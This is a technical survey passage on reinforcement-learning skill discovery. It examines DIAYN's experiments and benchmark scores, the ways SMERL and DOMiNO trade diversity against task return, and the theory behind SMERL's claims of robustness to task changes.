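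Maximising mutual information pushes skills apart. It is mathematically equivalent to finding the distribution that minimises the divergence from the farthest achievable policy, much like placing a fire station to minimise the longest journey.

The theorem's guarantee is narrow. It applies to the average over the skills, not to any one skill, and it protects against the worst case, which may be unlike the tasks people actually set. It also assumes that the agent can move directly from one state distribution to another, a model of adaptation that Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine themselves describe as "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". A real learner can only adjust its network's weights, and it has to collect experience to find out how each adjustment changes the states it visits. In practice, researchers usually pick the best skill and train it further, which the theorem does not cover.

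### What the skills looked like

Eysenbach and colleagues began their experiments with a point that starts in the centre of a square box and can move up to a tenth of the box's width in each direction per step. Six skills spread out from the centre and away from one another. In the hallway test, skills share a corridor and separate in the room beyond. The evidence for both results is a plot of the skills' paths.

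"Diversity Is All You Need" also tests DIAYN on two small control problems: mountain car, in which a car has to climb a hill, and inverted pendulum, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. DIAYN found skills that solved both without receiving the task reward. Some pendulum skills held the cart steady at different places along the track, while others rocked it back and forth with different widths and rhythms. Most of the successful mountain-car skills first reversed to build up speed for the climb, but some set off forwards and turned back later. Across five random seeds, the skills' task rewards became more spread out during training.

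The larger tests used half-cheetah, the one-legged hopper and the four-legged ant, whose state has 111 numbers. The descriptions of behaviour below come from videos and still frames, and the scores measure performance on the standard task of moving forwards.

| Robot | Behaviours | Task reward of the skills | Typical reward after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Running forwards and backwards at various speeds, flipping, falling over | About −100 for running in place, backflips or flopping on its nose; much higher for running forwards and much lower for running backwards | 1,000 to 5,000 |
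| Hopper | Balancing, hopping forwards and backwards, diving | At least 1,000 for hopping or standing through the whole episode; 100 to 1,000 for aggressive hops or dives; under 100 for falling at once | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Ant | Jumping, walking in curves, rotating on the spot, flipping onto its back | None above 1,000 | 700 to 2,000 |

The ant's task reward includes a bonus for staying alive and a penalty for effort, so an untrained ant that does almost nothing scores about 1,000. No learned skill scored higher. None of the skills made the ant walk in a straight line, and most made it move in arcs. This is to be expected, because the objective rewards a recognisable curve as much as a recognisable straight line.

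The best hopper skills scored at the lower end of what ordinary training achieves, but a hopper can score 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode. The paper's claim that DIAYN often solves benchmark tasks without using their reward is therefore well supported for the two small control problems, less well supported for the hopper, and false for the ant.

The spread of task rewards is also only indirect evidence of variety, because it reflects how well the skills do one particular thing, and two very different gaits could earn the same score. A more direct measurement comes from 20 skills on half-cheetah, again with five seeds. The discriminator's average log-probability for the correct skill kept rising during training while action entropy soon levelled off, so the skills became easier to recognise without becoming deterministic.

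Eysenbach and colleagues also scored the skills on running, jumping and moving away from the starting point. On each, some DIAYN skills did well, but a policy trained with VIME, an exploration bonus, did poorly. The comparison favours DIAYN because it compares the best of many skills with a single policy.

### Putting the skills to use

The first use of the learned skills is as a starting point for training on a task. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on half-cheetah, hopper and ant. For each robot, they copied the policy and critic from the skill with the highest task reward, trained them on that reward, and compared the result with a network of the same size that started from random weights. The critic had learned to predict the diversity reward, but they found that this reward was close to the true task reward for the best skill. Averaged over five seeds, the pretrained policies learned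 faster on all three robots.

The plots leave out the steps spent on pretraining. Eysenbach and colleagues justify this by assuming that simulation steps are plentiful and only task-reward evaluations are scarce, or that many later tasks will reuse the pretraining. Under that assumption, the result shows that skills can save task-reward evaluations, but not that they save training time on a single task. Finding the best skill also requires scoring all of them on the task, which uses some of the evaluations the method is supposed to save.

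A second use is to combine skills. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a higher-level controller that chooses one skill, lets it run for a fixed number of steps and then chooses again. They first tested the controller on the point in the box, using five random seeds and 25 goals spread across the box. Reward rose with the number of skills. Since one skill was enough to reach a goal, this experiment tested how well the skills covered the box rather than how well the controller could combine them.

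Two harder tasks required the controller to combine skills. In one, half-cheetah had to get over hurdles 25 centimetres high, placed every three metres, and the controller chose a new skill every 10 steps. In the other, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order, going around the corners of a four-metre square and returning to the first. It earned one point whenever it came within half a metre of the next waypoint, and the controller chose a new skill every 100 steps. DIAYN outperformed VIME, SAC and another standard algorithm, TRPO, on both tasks.

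These measured results on sparse-reward tasks are the paper's best evidence that the skills are useful. However, none of the competing algorithms used a hierarchy or pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether DIAYN's skills helped more than any other reasonable set of movements would have.

On the ant task, Eysenbach and colleagues also tried giving the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass. The skills then had to differ in where the ant went, and the score improved. This shows how much the designer's choice of discriminator input affects the skills. Restricting the input also makes the method less unsupervised, because someone has to know in advance that position matters.

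The third use is imitation. Given the sequence of states in a demonstration, the program picks the skill to which the discriminator gives the highest combined probability:

ẑ = argmax_z Σₜ log q(z|sₜ).

Choosing a skill to match a demonstration requires no further training and no record of the demonstrator's actions. On half-cheetah, the chosen skills reproduced demonstrations of standing upright, flipping and falling face-first, but not a handstand. Eysenbach and colleagues judged these four cases by eye.

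"Diversity Is All You Need" tested imitation on 600 tasks in small control problems, measuring accuracy by the distance between the demonstrated and reproduced trajectories. A set of 50 skills came closer to the demonstrations than a set of 5. The discriminator's probability also predicted how close the match would be, so it could warn a user before a bad imitation runs on a real machine. But the demonstrations came from skills that DIAYN had learned with a different random seed, so the test shows only that one run of DIAYN can approximate the behaviours of another. A human demonstrator might do something that neither run contains.

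### A common benchmark

In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) tested DIAYN and seven other methods on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has four tasks for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a robotic arm called Jaco. Each method first trains for up to 2 million steps without task reward, then for 100,000 steps on a task. Its score is compared with that of an agent trained on the task from scratch for 100,000 steps. The researchers ran ten seeds per task.

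DIAYN scored below the agent trained from scratch on ten of the twelve tasks when it received the robot's state directly and had 100,000 steps of pretraining. At making the walker flip, it scored 352, compared with 538 for the agent trained from scratch. The maximum score is 1,000 for the walker and quadruped and 250 for the arm, according to *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023). DIAYN was ahead only at making the quadruped jump and run, by margins smaller than the measurement error.

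On the arm, longer pretraining made the results worse:

| Target for the arm | From scratch | DIAYN, 100,000 steps of pretraining | DIAYN, 2 million steps of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right | 117 | 44 | 31 |
| Top left | 116 | 26 | 11 |
| Top right | 94 | 59 | 19 |

When the methods learned from camera images instead, DIAYN with 2 million steps of pretraining beat training from scratch on six of the eight walker and quadruped tasks. Most of these differences were small. The largest was on quadruped standing, where DIAYN scored 426 and training from scratch scored 309. Other methods gained much more on some tasks. Disagreement, which rewards visits to states where several learned models make different predictions, scored 339 on walker flipping, compared with 114 for DIAYN and 81 for training from scratch.

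The three skill-learning methods in the benchmark, including DIAYN, did worse as a group than methods that reward prediction errors or wide coverage of states. No method solved the benchmark by matching an agent trained on the task for 2 million steps, and the best reached 40 to 70% of that agent's performance. In half of the 18 comparisons across groups of methods, bodies and types of input, longer pretraining didn't improve performance or made it worse.

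The benchmark also changed DIAYN in ways that may have hurt its performance. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues ran every method on the same learning algorithm to compare them fairly. They used DDPG because SAC can lose its randomness during training. DDPG learns one action for each state and adds noise of a fixed size. It has no entropy term, so this version of DIAYN lacks the part of the objective that is meant to make skills more distinct. The benchmark also drew a new skill every 50 steps, whereas the original kept one skill for the whole episode. The poor scores are therefore weaker evidence about the original algorithm than about this implementation.

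### Did the simulator help?

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues proposed another reason for the gap between DIAYN's original results and its benchmark scores. The original robots came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments in which an episode may end when the robot falls, which reveals part of the task. Benchmark episodes always run for their full length, so a robot can earn the diversity reward on the ground. With only 16 skills, the easiest ones to recognise may be different ways of lying there.

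*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested part of this explanation on the hopper by comparing DIAYN with an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step. In the Gym version, where a fall ends the episode, the constant-reward agent got a higher task score than DIAYN. In a version with fixed-length episodes, both scored close to zero, while a method that rewards prediction errors still made some progress.

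DIAYN's reward also favours staying upright, because the positive constant −log p(z) is added at every step and longer episodes therefore earn more. Much of the hopper's high task reward in the original experiments may have come from this incentive rather than from diversity. The discriminator may still be useful, because an agent with a constant reward learns only one behaviour, and the test measured task reward but not variety. The explanation fits half-cheetah less well, because its standard Gym episodes do not end when it falls.

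Laskin, Liu and colleagues also ran the full benchmark with their own method, CIC, which rewards wide coverage directly and uses the skill label mainly to learn a useful representation of movement. They averaged the middle half of all run scores, scaled so that 1 matches an agent trained on the task for 2 million steps. DIAYN scored 0.40, the best earlier method (ProtoRL, which rewards coverage) scored 0.65, and CIC scored 0.77.

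*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores that earlier methods had not reached, using an agent that works from camera images and learns a model of its environment during pretraining. This result is little evidence about discriminators, because much of the benefit came from the environment being almost identical in pretraining and fine-tuning.

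Later work also suggests that the benchmark underestimated DIAYN. In *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods on the same twelve tasks, with ten seeds each. They used the first 4,000 steps of task training to choose a skill, and returned the robot to its starting state before each trial. The original procedure switched skills mid-episode, so a skill might begin with the robot already on the floor. DIAYN scored noticeably higher under the new procedure, so some of its earlier weakness came from choosing the wrong skill rather than lacking good ones. It still scored below the paper's own method, whose closest competitor among skill-learning methods was CIC.

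### Recent comparisons of skill sets

Many recent papers evaluate skills by how much ground they cover. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) counted the different positions a robot reached and tested whether its skills could take it to a given goal. The comparison, run in six environments with ten seeds, included DIAYN and METRA, which rewards skills for travelling far in a learned map of states. METRA and the paper's new method, CSF, did best in most settings, but on half-cheetah all the methods reached goals about equally well.

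Zheng and colleagues also tested whether mutual information alone works as a reward. CSF estimates mutual information with a two-part formula. The first part rewards movement in the direction that z specifies on the learned map, and the second subtracts an amount that grows with the size of the movement in any direction. When they used the whole formula as the reward, CSF failed to discover skills on the ant. When they dropped the second part, it performed about as well as METRA. Mutual information was still useful for learning the map, even though it failed as a reward. The result does not transfer directly to DIAYN, because CSF uses continuous skills and a different estimator.

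A maze experiment in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) shows a trade-off between keeping skills distinct and covering the maze. DIAYN's skills followed separate paths but never reached the far corner. CIC covered more of the maze than any other method, but its skills' paths overlapped. The paper's own method, SD3, compromised between the two.

Coverage is a narrow test of a skill set because it usually records only where the body goes. A robot that learns to balance, flip and hop on one spot gains almost no coverage, although those behaviours helped make DIAYN's videos striking. Coverage does measure what a robot needs for navigation, where DIAYN is now mainly a historical baseline. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) still includes DIAYN in its ant and maze tests but aims to improve on METRA. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised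 Skill Discovery* uses METRA as the reference in its coverage tests and reports broader coverage on both of its four-legged robots.

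## How can the policies be kept near the best achievable return?

To get several good solutions to one task, the training program has to combine the diversity reward with the task reward. It can add the two with a fixed weight, give the diversity reward only to policies that already do well (as SMERL does), or change the weight during training as each policy's return rises and falls.

### A fixed weighted sum

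In the simplest scheme, a policy receives

r(s,a) + α·[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

at every step, where r is the task reward. The weight α sets the value of diversity and has nothing to do with the entropy weight of the same name. Kumar and colleagues used this sum as a baseline with α = 0.5.

A short calculation gives the most that it can cost. Suppose that episodes last H steps (H without brackets is a number of steps, not an entropy), there is no discounting or entropy bonus, and the discriminator outputs exact probabilities. Let R* be the best achievable return. One possible policy set consists of N copies of the best policy. Its average return is R* and its diversity reward is zero, since every state is equally likely under each copy. A set that maximises the weighted sum must score at least as well as this one. Its diversity reward averages I(S;Z) per step, which cannot exceed log N, so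 diversity contributes at most α·H·log N per episode. The rest has to come from the task:

average return ≥ R* − α·H·log N.

With 200 steps and five policies, the average return can fall short of the best by at most 161 for α = 0.5 and 3,219 for α = 10. For comparison, the five policies that SMERL learned on a simulated walker returned between 794 and 894. A loss of 161 would be about a fifth of those returns, while the limit of 3,219 is larger than the returns themselves and so gives no protection.

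With two policies, the average loss can be arbitrarily close to the limit. Suppose each policy can stay in the best state or in another state that gives c less task reward per step. If both stay in the best state, they earn no diversity reward. If they separate, each earns a diversity reward of α·log 2 per step and one of them loses c. Separating therefore gives a higher total whenever c is less than 2α·log 2. When c is just below that value, the average loss per step is just below α·log 2. One policy accounts for all of this loss, which the bound allows because it limits only the average across the set.

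The limit grows with the length of the episode and the number of policies. The effect of α also depends on the scale of the task reward. Doubling every task reward halves the influence of diversity at the same α, so a weight that works on one task may be far too high or too low on another.

### SMERL's condition

SMERL starts from a problem that limits the loss directly. Kumar and colleagues write it as

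maximise I(τ;Z) subject to R(π_z) ≥ R* − ε for every z,

where τ is a whole trajectory, R(π_z) is the return of the policy with index z, and ε is the tolerance. No policy may lose more than ε, however many policies there are and however long the episodes last.

The mutual information between a whole trajectory τ and the policy label Z is hard to compute because it involves the probabilities of all possible trajectories. Kumar and colleagues replace it with a sum over single states, using the inequality I(τ;Z) ≥ Σ I(S_t;Z), which they take from earlier work. The inequality is false as written. Suppose a coin toss selects one of two policies, which always stay in opposite halves of an arena for 200 steps. Each state reveals the policy, so the right-hand side is 200·log 2, or about 139 nats. The left-hand side cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because Z has only two possible values.

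A valid version uses the average over steps. A trajectory contains each of its states, so it reveals at least as much about z as any one of them does:

I(τ;Z) ≥ (1/H)·Σ I(S_t;Z).

SMERL's discriminator does not receive the time step, which can only reduce the information it captures, so the average diversity reward is still a lower bound on I(τ;Z). Correcting the sum to an average leaves the algorithm unchanged, because dividing by H does not affect which set of policies is best under the constraint. When the diversity term is part of a reward, multiplying α by H cancels the division. For example, a weight of 10 on the sum over 200 steps is the same as a weight of 2,000 on the average.

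To enforce the constraint, SMERL switches the diversity reward on and off:

r_SMERL = r(s,a) + α·1[R(π_z) ≥ R* − ε]·[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train one ordinary SAC agent on the task and use its return as the estimate of R*.
2. Draw z uniformly and run the policy for that z for a whole episode.
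3. Add up the task rewards of the episode and compare the total with R* − ε.
4. Give every step its task reward. If the episode passed the test, add α times the diversity reward.
5. Update the policy and the discriminator as in DIAYN, then return to step 2.

Kumar and colleagues estimated R* from the final performance of a single SAC run in each environment. They tried tolerances of 10, 20 and 30% of R* and weights from 0.1 to 10, and chose a tolerance of 10% and a weight of α = 10 for the simulated robots. In the point arena they used a tolerance of 5%. On their half-cheetah task the reward is minus the distance to a goal, so returns are negative and the tolerance has to be a percentage of their absolute value. If the best return is −70, the sensible threshold is −77, because subtracting 10% of −70 would give −63, which even the best policy could not reach.

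A threshold based on a single run can be too low. If SAC plateaus at a return of 700 on a task where 900 is possible, a 10% tolerance lets policies earn the diversity reward with a return of only 630. SMERL does not update its estimate of the best return when one of its own policies does better.

### What happens inside the tolerance

Suppose the best return is 900 over 200 steps, the tolerance is 90, and one of five policies returns 850. Its task reward averages 4.25 per step. At a step where the discriminator gives it a probability of 0.8, the diversity reward is log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4, or about 1.39, which α = 10 scales to 13.9. The policy then receives about 18.1 in total, more than three quarters of it for being recognisable. If its return drops below 810 (900 − 90), it receives only the task reward.

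A policy inside the band therefore has little reason to stay near the top of it. A policy that gives up the whole tolerance of 90 loses 0.45 per step. It makes up for that if the discriminator's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.84, since 10·log(0.84/0.80) is about 0.49. Unless the most distinctive behaviour also earns the highest return, the reward pushes the policy's return down towards 810, and the policy is likely to use up the tolerance.

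The lower edge is less sharp in practice than in the formula. Step 3 tests the return of a single episode, and returns vary, so a policy near 810 passes in some episodes and fails in others. The state does not indicate whether its episode will pass, so the critic learns an average over both outcomes. The diversity reward's influence therefore scales roughly with the pass rate, falling to about half its usual level if half the episodes pass. A policy's average return may settle slightly below the threshold.

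The switch can also encourage worse performance while the discriminator is inaccurate. If the discriminator gives a policy a probability of 0.1, the diversity reward is −6.9 per step, which outweighs the task reward of 4.25. The policy could then raise its total reward by performing badly enough to turn the diversity reward off. An accurate discriminator removes this problem, because a policy's average diversity reward is never negative when the probabilities are exact.

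In their 2021 paper on successor features, Zahavy and colleagues object that SMERL's technique is not guaranteed to solve the constrained problem, and a small example supports them. Suppose two policies run for 200 steps with α = 10 in an environment where there is only one way of doing the task, which returns 900, and everything else returns 0. If both policies do the task, they earn no diversity reward and the average score is 900. If one does the task and the other visits different states, the average task return falls to 450, but the successful policy earns a diversity reward of 10·200·log 2, about 1,386, for being recognisable. Averaged over the two policies, that adds 693, for a score of 1,143. The second set therefore scores higher under SMERL's objective, even though one of its policies breaks the constraint.

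SMERL's training loop does not directly encourage such a set. The failing policy receives only its task reward, and no update rewards it for making the other policy recognisable, so training pushes it back towards the task. The objection is correct about the formula but applies less to the algorithm.

### Letting the weight adapt

Zahavy and colleagues instead use a standard tool called a *constrained Markov decision process*, which has several reward functions. The policy maximises one of them while keeping its return under each of the others above a set minimum. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a self-driving car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. In Zahavy and colleagues' version, the policy maximises diversity while keeping its task return above the minimum.

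The usual method turns the constraint into a term with an adjustable price, the *Lagrange multiplier* λ:

L(π,λ) = D(π) + λ·[v(π) − β·v*], with λ ≥ 0.

D(π) is the policy's average diversity reward, v(π) is its average task reward, and v* is the best known average task reward. The *optimality ratio* β, which the papers call α, is the fraction of v* that every policy must reach. With β = 0.9 and a best return of 900, the threshold is 810, the same as SMERL's with a tolerance of 90. A ratio makes sense only when returns are positive, since a best return of −70 would give a threshold of −63, which is higher than the best return.

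Training updates the policy to increase L and the multiplier λ to decrease it. λ rises when the policy's return is below the threshold, which gives the task more weight, and falls when the return is above it, which gives diversity more weight.

A multiplier without an upper limit could make the reward enormous and upset training. Zahavy and colleagues therefore pass λ through the sigmoid function σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)), which lies between 0 and 1, and use it to share out the reward:

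r = σ(λ)·r_task + (1 − σ(λ))·r_diversity.

In this version λ itself can be negative. Every so many steps, the program changes λ by gradient descent on

f(λ) = σ(λ)·(v̂ − β·v*) − a·H(σ(λ)),

where v̂ is a running average of the policy's recent task reward per step. Take the policy that returns 850 over 200 steps. Its average is 4.25 per step and the threshold is 4.05, so the surplus is 0.20. If σ(λ) is 0.5, the first term has a slope of 0.25·0.20 = 0.05, and the update lowers λ. At a return of 780 the average is 3.90, the surplus becomes a deficit of 0.15, and λ rises.

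The last term, an entropy with weight a, keeps σ(λ) away from 0 and 1. Early in training, a policy may miss the threshold for a long time, which drives σ(λ) towards 1. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so without the entropy term λ would respond very slowly once the policy improved.

### Why not find the right weight and keep it?

It might seem that one could run this procedure once, note the final value of λ, and then use it as a fixed weight. Szepesvári shows why that fails, an error that Zahavy and colleagues call the "scalarization fallacy". His example, recast in terms of diversity, has a policy that spends a fraction x of its time on the task and the rest on something distinctive, and must spend at least half its time on the task. The Lagrangian is

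L = (1 − x) + λ·(x − 1/2).

The best choice is x = 0 if λ is below 1 and x = 1 if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, the correct multiplier, L equals 1/2 for every x, so a learner with this fixed reward has no reason to prefer the solution, x = 1/2, over abandoning the task altogether. Therefore, no fixed weight makes the learner prefer x = 1/2.

Mutual information makes this kind of jump more likely. It is convex, so both it and the weighted sum are highest at a vertex of the set of achievable state distributions. As the weight changes, the best policy jumps from one vertex to another. The constraint cuts through that set, and the best policy that satisfies it may lie on the cut, between vertices, where a fixed weight would not select it.

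Zahavy and colleagues also give two practical arguments for a constrained method over a weighted sum of the two rewards. First, a fixed weight needs tuning for each problem, whereas the multiplier adapts. Second, in some of their experiments, policies could differ only by doing the task badly. In that case, a constrained method returns good policies that are all alike, while a weighted sum may swing between the two rewards and produce nothing useful. If the policies are meant as fallbacks, the constrained method's result is easier to accept.

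An adaptive multiplier can oscillate too. In the example, a policy that follows the current λ goes to x = 0 whenever λ is below 1 and to x = 1 whenever it is above, so the multiplier keeps overshooting. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should change faster than the policy, and that almost all learning papers that used two speeds did the opposite. In his simulation, the policy settled at 1/2 when it changed more slowly than the multiplier, and kept oscillating between the extremes when it changed faster.

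### DOMiNO

Zahavy and colleagues' 2021 method trains its policies one after another. The first maximises the task reward alone, which sets v*, and each later one maximises its difference from those before it, subject to the constraint. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) train the whole set at once, with one network and an index z, as in SMERL. The first policy receives only the task reward, and each of the others has its own multiplier. The first policy's running average serves as v*, so the threshold changes during training.

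DOMiNO does not use a discriminator. It describes each state by a list of features φ(s), here the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, and each policy i by the average ψ_i of those features over the states it visits. The diversity of the set is half the sum, over all policies, of the squared distance from ψ_i to its nearest neighbour ψ_j. The gradient of this measure gives the reward:

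r_diversity(s) = φ(s)·(ψ_i − ψ_j).

Suppose the only feature is the height of the left foot. If a policy averages 0.4 and its nearest neighbour averages 0.1, the policy receives a reward of 0.3 times the foot's height in each state, which encourages it to lift the foot higher. This reward keeps growing as the two policies move apart, unlike the discriminator's reward.

A second version lets the designer choose how far apart the policies should be. It multiplies the diversity reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the target distance. The factor is 7/8 at half the target distance and −7 at twice the target, so the reward pushes policies apart when they are too close and pulls them together when they are too far apart. At the target the factor is zero, which leaves only the task reward to optimise.

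On a task that rewards a simulated two-legged walker for standing, DOMiNO learned ten policies with a ratio of 0.9. Some stood on both legs, others stood on one leg with the other raised in front or behind, and one stamped. The return closely followed the chosen ratio whatever the size of the set. Lower ratios gave more diversity, though not always on the walking task. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that walking poorly may be less stable than walking well, and so may offer fewer distinct forms.

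In the DOMiNO experiments, policies also only just met the constraint: at a ratio of 0.9, a policy tends to return about 90% of the best. This follows from the update, because λ keeps falling as long as the return is above the required level. DOMiNO policies therefore give up about as much return as the constraint allows, as the arithmetic above predicts for SMERL. The tolerance set by β or ε is thus the loss to expect.

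### How the schemes compare

Zahavy and colleagues compared four ways of combining the rewards on the standing task. All four used the feature-distance reward, so that only the combination differed. In the table, c is a fixed weight.

| Scheme | Reward when the return is below the threshold | Reward when it is above | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | c·task + (1 − c)·diversity | The same | c |
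| SMERL | task | task + c·diversity | c and β |
| Reverse SMERL | task + c·diversity | c·diversity | c and β |
| DOMiNO | Weight moves towards the task | Weight moves towards diversity | β |

With ten policies and five seeds per setting, increasing c in the weighted sum made the set jump from high diversity with poor returns to high returns with no diversity, with little in between, much as Szepesvári's example predicts. DOMiNO's results moved smoothly along the best trade-off that any scheme achieved. SMERL and its reverse reached that trade-off only for some values of c.

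SMERL's weight also transferred poorly between set sizes, since the value tuned for ten policies, 0.5, produced no diversity in sets of any other size, whatever the ratio. But when Zahavy and colleagues later tested the policies in changed environments, SMERL with a weight of 1 did about as well as DOMiNO. They explain that both are "valid solutions to the same CMDP", a more favourable assessment of SMERL than the 2021 objection.

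These results support an adaptive weight mainly because it is easier to set. The evidence is narrow, since the comparison of the schemes' trade-offs covers one task and was run by the team that built DOMiNO. That comparison also replaces SMERL's discriminator with a distance. The discriminator's reward never exceeds log N per step, while the distance reward changes in size as the policies separate, which could make a fixed c harder to tune than in the original SMERL.

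DOMiNO also lacks the guarantee that its constrained formulation suggests. A solution to the constrained problem is near-optimal by definition, but training may not find one. The theory behind the method covers convex minimisation, whereas maximising diversity is not a convex problem, and Zahavy and colleagues leave a proof of convergence outside the scope of their work. Their multipliers have a higher learning rate than the network (0.001 against 0.0001), which is the order Szepesvári recommends, but different optimisers update the two, so the rates are only a rough guide to their speeds.

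### Variations on the constraint

Multipliers also work with a discriminator. *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023) uses bounded multipliers to balance log q(z|s) against a reward for imitating an expert. It changes them slowly so that the reward does not shift abruptly between rounds of training. This is the opposite of Szepesvári's advice, so the practical choice remains open. *Dual-Force* (2025) still builds on the same constrained formulation.

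A task with several goals can have several constraints. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) uses three optimality ratios to set how much task reward the policies may give up for diversity. Loosening any one of these ratios made the behaviour more diverse.

*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) constrains behaviour instead of return. Here z describes the desired behaviour, for example as a list of target feature values, and the policy maximises return while keeping its average features within a set distance of z. When the policy meets this constraint, the multiplier falls and return counts for more. The user gets the requested behaviour with the best return compatible with it, but the method sets no minimum return. It therefore suits a user who wants a particular gait better than one who needs every policy to be a working fallback.

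### Near the best known return

All the schemes with a threshold depend on an estimate of the best return, v*. Braun and colleagues found that this estimate strongly affects the outcome in a test on four robot tasks with five seeds each. Their version of the constrained method sets v* to the highest value that any policy in the set has reached so far, including a policy trained on the task alone. Both return and diversity were lower without this running maximum. Using it also improved plain DOMiNO, whose training Fu and colleagues had found unstable.

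Braun and colleagues' method begins by searching for good trajectories, but setting v* to the best return from that search at the outset made the results worse. A high threshold suppresses diversity from the start, whereas one that starts low and rises gives policies time to become different before the task reward takes over. SMERL fixes its threshold before training the set, so its policies receive no diversity reward until they are already good at the task, by which time they may all have learned the same solution.

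A running maximum also has a weakness, since one estimate that is too high by chance can permanently raise the threshold. Zahavy and colleagues tried setting v* to the highest current value in the set and saw little difference, probably because the task-only policy was usually the best one.

Braun and colleagues also made the collision penalty much larger in a task where a robot arm has to press a button. DOMiNO's policies then avoided touching anything, and their returns ended near zero. The constraint does not prevent this kind of failure because it compares each policy with the best return found so far. If the task-only policy also keeps away from the button, the other policies can count as near-optimal without doing anything useful.

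## Does a set of different solutions withstand changes in the task?

Kumar and colleagues intended SMERL's policies as fallbacks that could replace training on many variations of a task. In the setting they call *few-shot robustness*, the program trains on a single task and is then given a changed one, where it may try each policy once before choosing one.

Kumar and colleagues want the policy set Π̄ that maximises

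min over M′ of [ max over π in Π̄ of R_M′(π) ],

where M′ is a changed task and R_M′(π) is the return of policy π on it. The inner maximum means that only the best policy in the set counts for each change, and the minimum means that the set is only as good as its result on the worst change. A program that trains only on the original task M cannot optimise this directly. The theory therefore has to say which changes it can prepare for by training on M alone.

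### The changes that the theory covers

The theory allows M′ to have different rewards and different transition probabilities, but the states, actions and starting conditions stay the same. M′ belongs to the *MDP robustness set* if its best policy meets two conditions:

- On the original task, its return is within ε of the best.
- It produces the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, on both tasks.

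In the square arena, a short wall across the diagonal can satisfy both conditions. The best policy goes around the wall, and it would follow the same path if the wall were not there. The theory covers this change if the detour lowers the return on the original task by no more than ε. It does not cover moving the goal to another corner, because a policy that heads there does badly on the original task. It also does not cover ice on the whole floor, because the ice would change every policy's trajectory.

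Kumar and colleagues pair these tasks with a *policy robustness set*, which contains every deterministic policy (one with a fixed action for each state) whose return on the original task is within ε of the best. Four propositions connect the two sets to SMERL's objective.

### From changed tasks to policies

By Proposition 1, the best policy for any covered change is in the policy robustness set. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a covered change must have a best policy that is near-optimal on the original task. Every finite Markov decision process also has a deterministic best policy.

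Conversely, every policy in the policy robustness set is the best one for some covered change (Proposition 2). The published proof multiplies the transition probabilities by the ratio of two policies' action probabilities, which divides by zero wherever two deterministic policies choose different actions. The proposition is still true, and changing only the reward proves it more simply. If the reward is 1 for every action that a given policy in the set would take and 0 for any other, that policy is the best one, and its trajectories are the same as before because the transitions have not changed.

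Together, the two propositions make the guarantee very hard to meet. Any near-optimal policy could be the best one after some change that the guarantee covers, and a set without that policy's trajectories is not fully robust to that change.

Proposition 3 replaces returns on unknown tasks with a quantity that the program can measure on the original task. The new objective is to choose Π̄ to maximise

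min over π̂ of [ max over π in Π̄ of E(log p(τ|π)) ],

where π̂ is any policy in the policy robustness set, τ is a trajectory that π̂ produces, and p(τ|π) is the probability that π would produce it too. A set scores well if, for every near-optimal policy, it contains one that behaves the same way.

A set that contains all the near-optimal policies is the best possible under both objectives. For a smaller set, the objectives can give different results. If the set lacks the best route around a wall but has one that is a single step longer, it loses very little return. However, a deterministic policy on the longer route gives the best route a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the set contains a matching policy.

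### What the mutual information has to assume

By Proposition 4, maximising I(τ;Z) among near-optimal policies gives the same set as the matching objective. This holds if the dynamics are deterministic, meaning an action in a given state always has the same result, and if there are at least as many policies as the policy robustness set contains.

Under these assumptions, suppose a task with a fixed starting state has N near-optimal trajectories and SMERL trains N deterministic policies. The mutual information reaches its maximum, log N, only if every policy follows a different trajectory, so the set covers all N. The published proof is less clear than this argument because it replaces the entropy of one policy's trajectories, which is zero here, with the entropy of the trajectories across the whole set.

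The result can fail when the dynamics are random. For example, a robot might be sent at random into one of two rooms, where turning either left or right leads to the goal. There are four deterministic policies. If the set contains all four, observing the room and the turn rules out two of them, so the trajectory provides log 2 nats of information about the policy. A set with two copies of "always left" and two of "always right" also provides log 2 nats. If the task then changes so that only left works in the first room and only right works in the second, one of the four distinct policies always succeeds, but every policy in the duplicated set fails half the time.

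The required number of policies is a more serious problem. A task with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies. If one in a thousand is near-optimal, there are about a thousand near-optimal policies, and SMERL's five are about half a percent of them. Some of these policies may differ only in states that they never reach, so a smaller set could be enough. But even if seven states had a forced action and three allowed a free choice, 64 policies would be near-optimal. The simulated robots have continuous actions, so they generally have infinitely many near-optimal policies.

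Any five perfectly distinguishable policies give I(τ;Z) its maximum value for five policies, log 5. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, with too few policies, they would need a measure of distance between trajectories to say how much better one choice of policies is than another. SMERL has no such measure. The propositions therefore explain why a complete set of near-optimal policies would be robust, but guarantee nothing about the five that SMERL trains.

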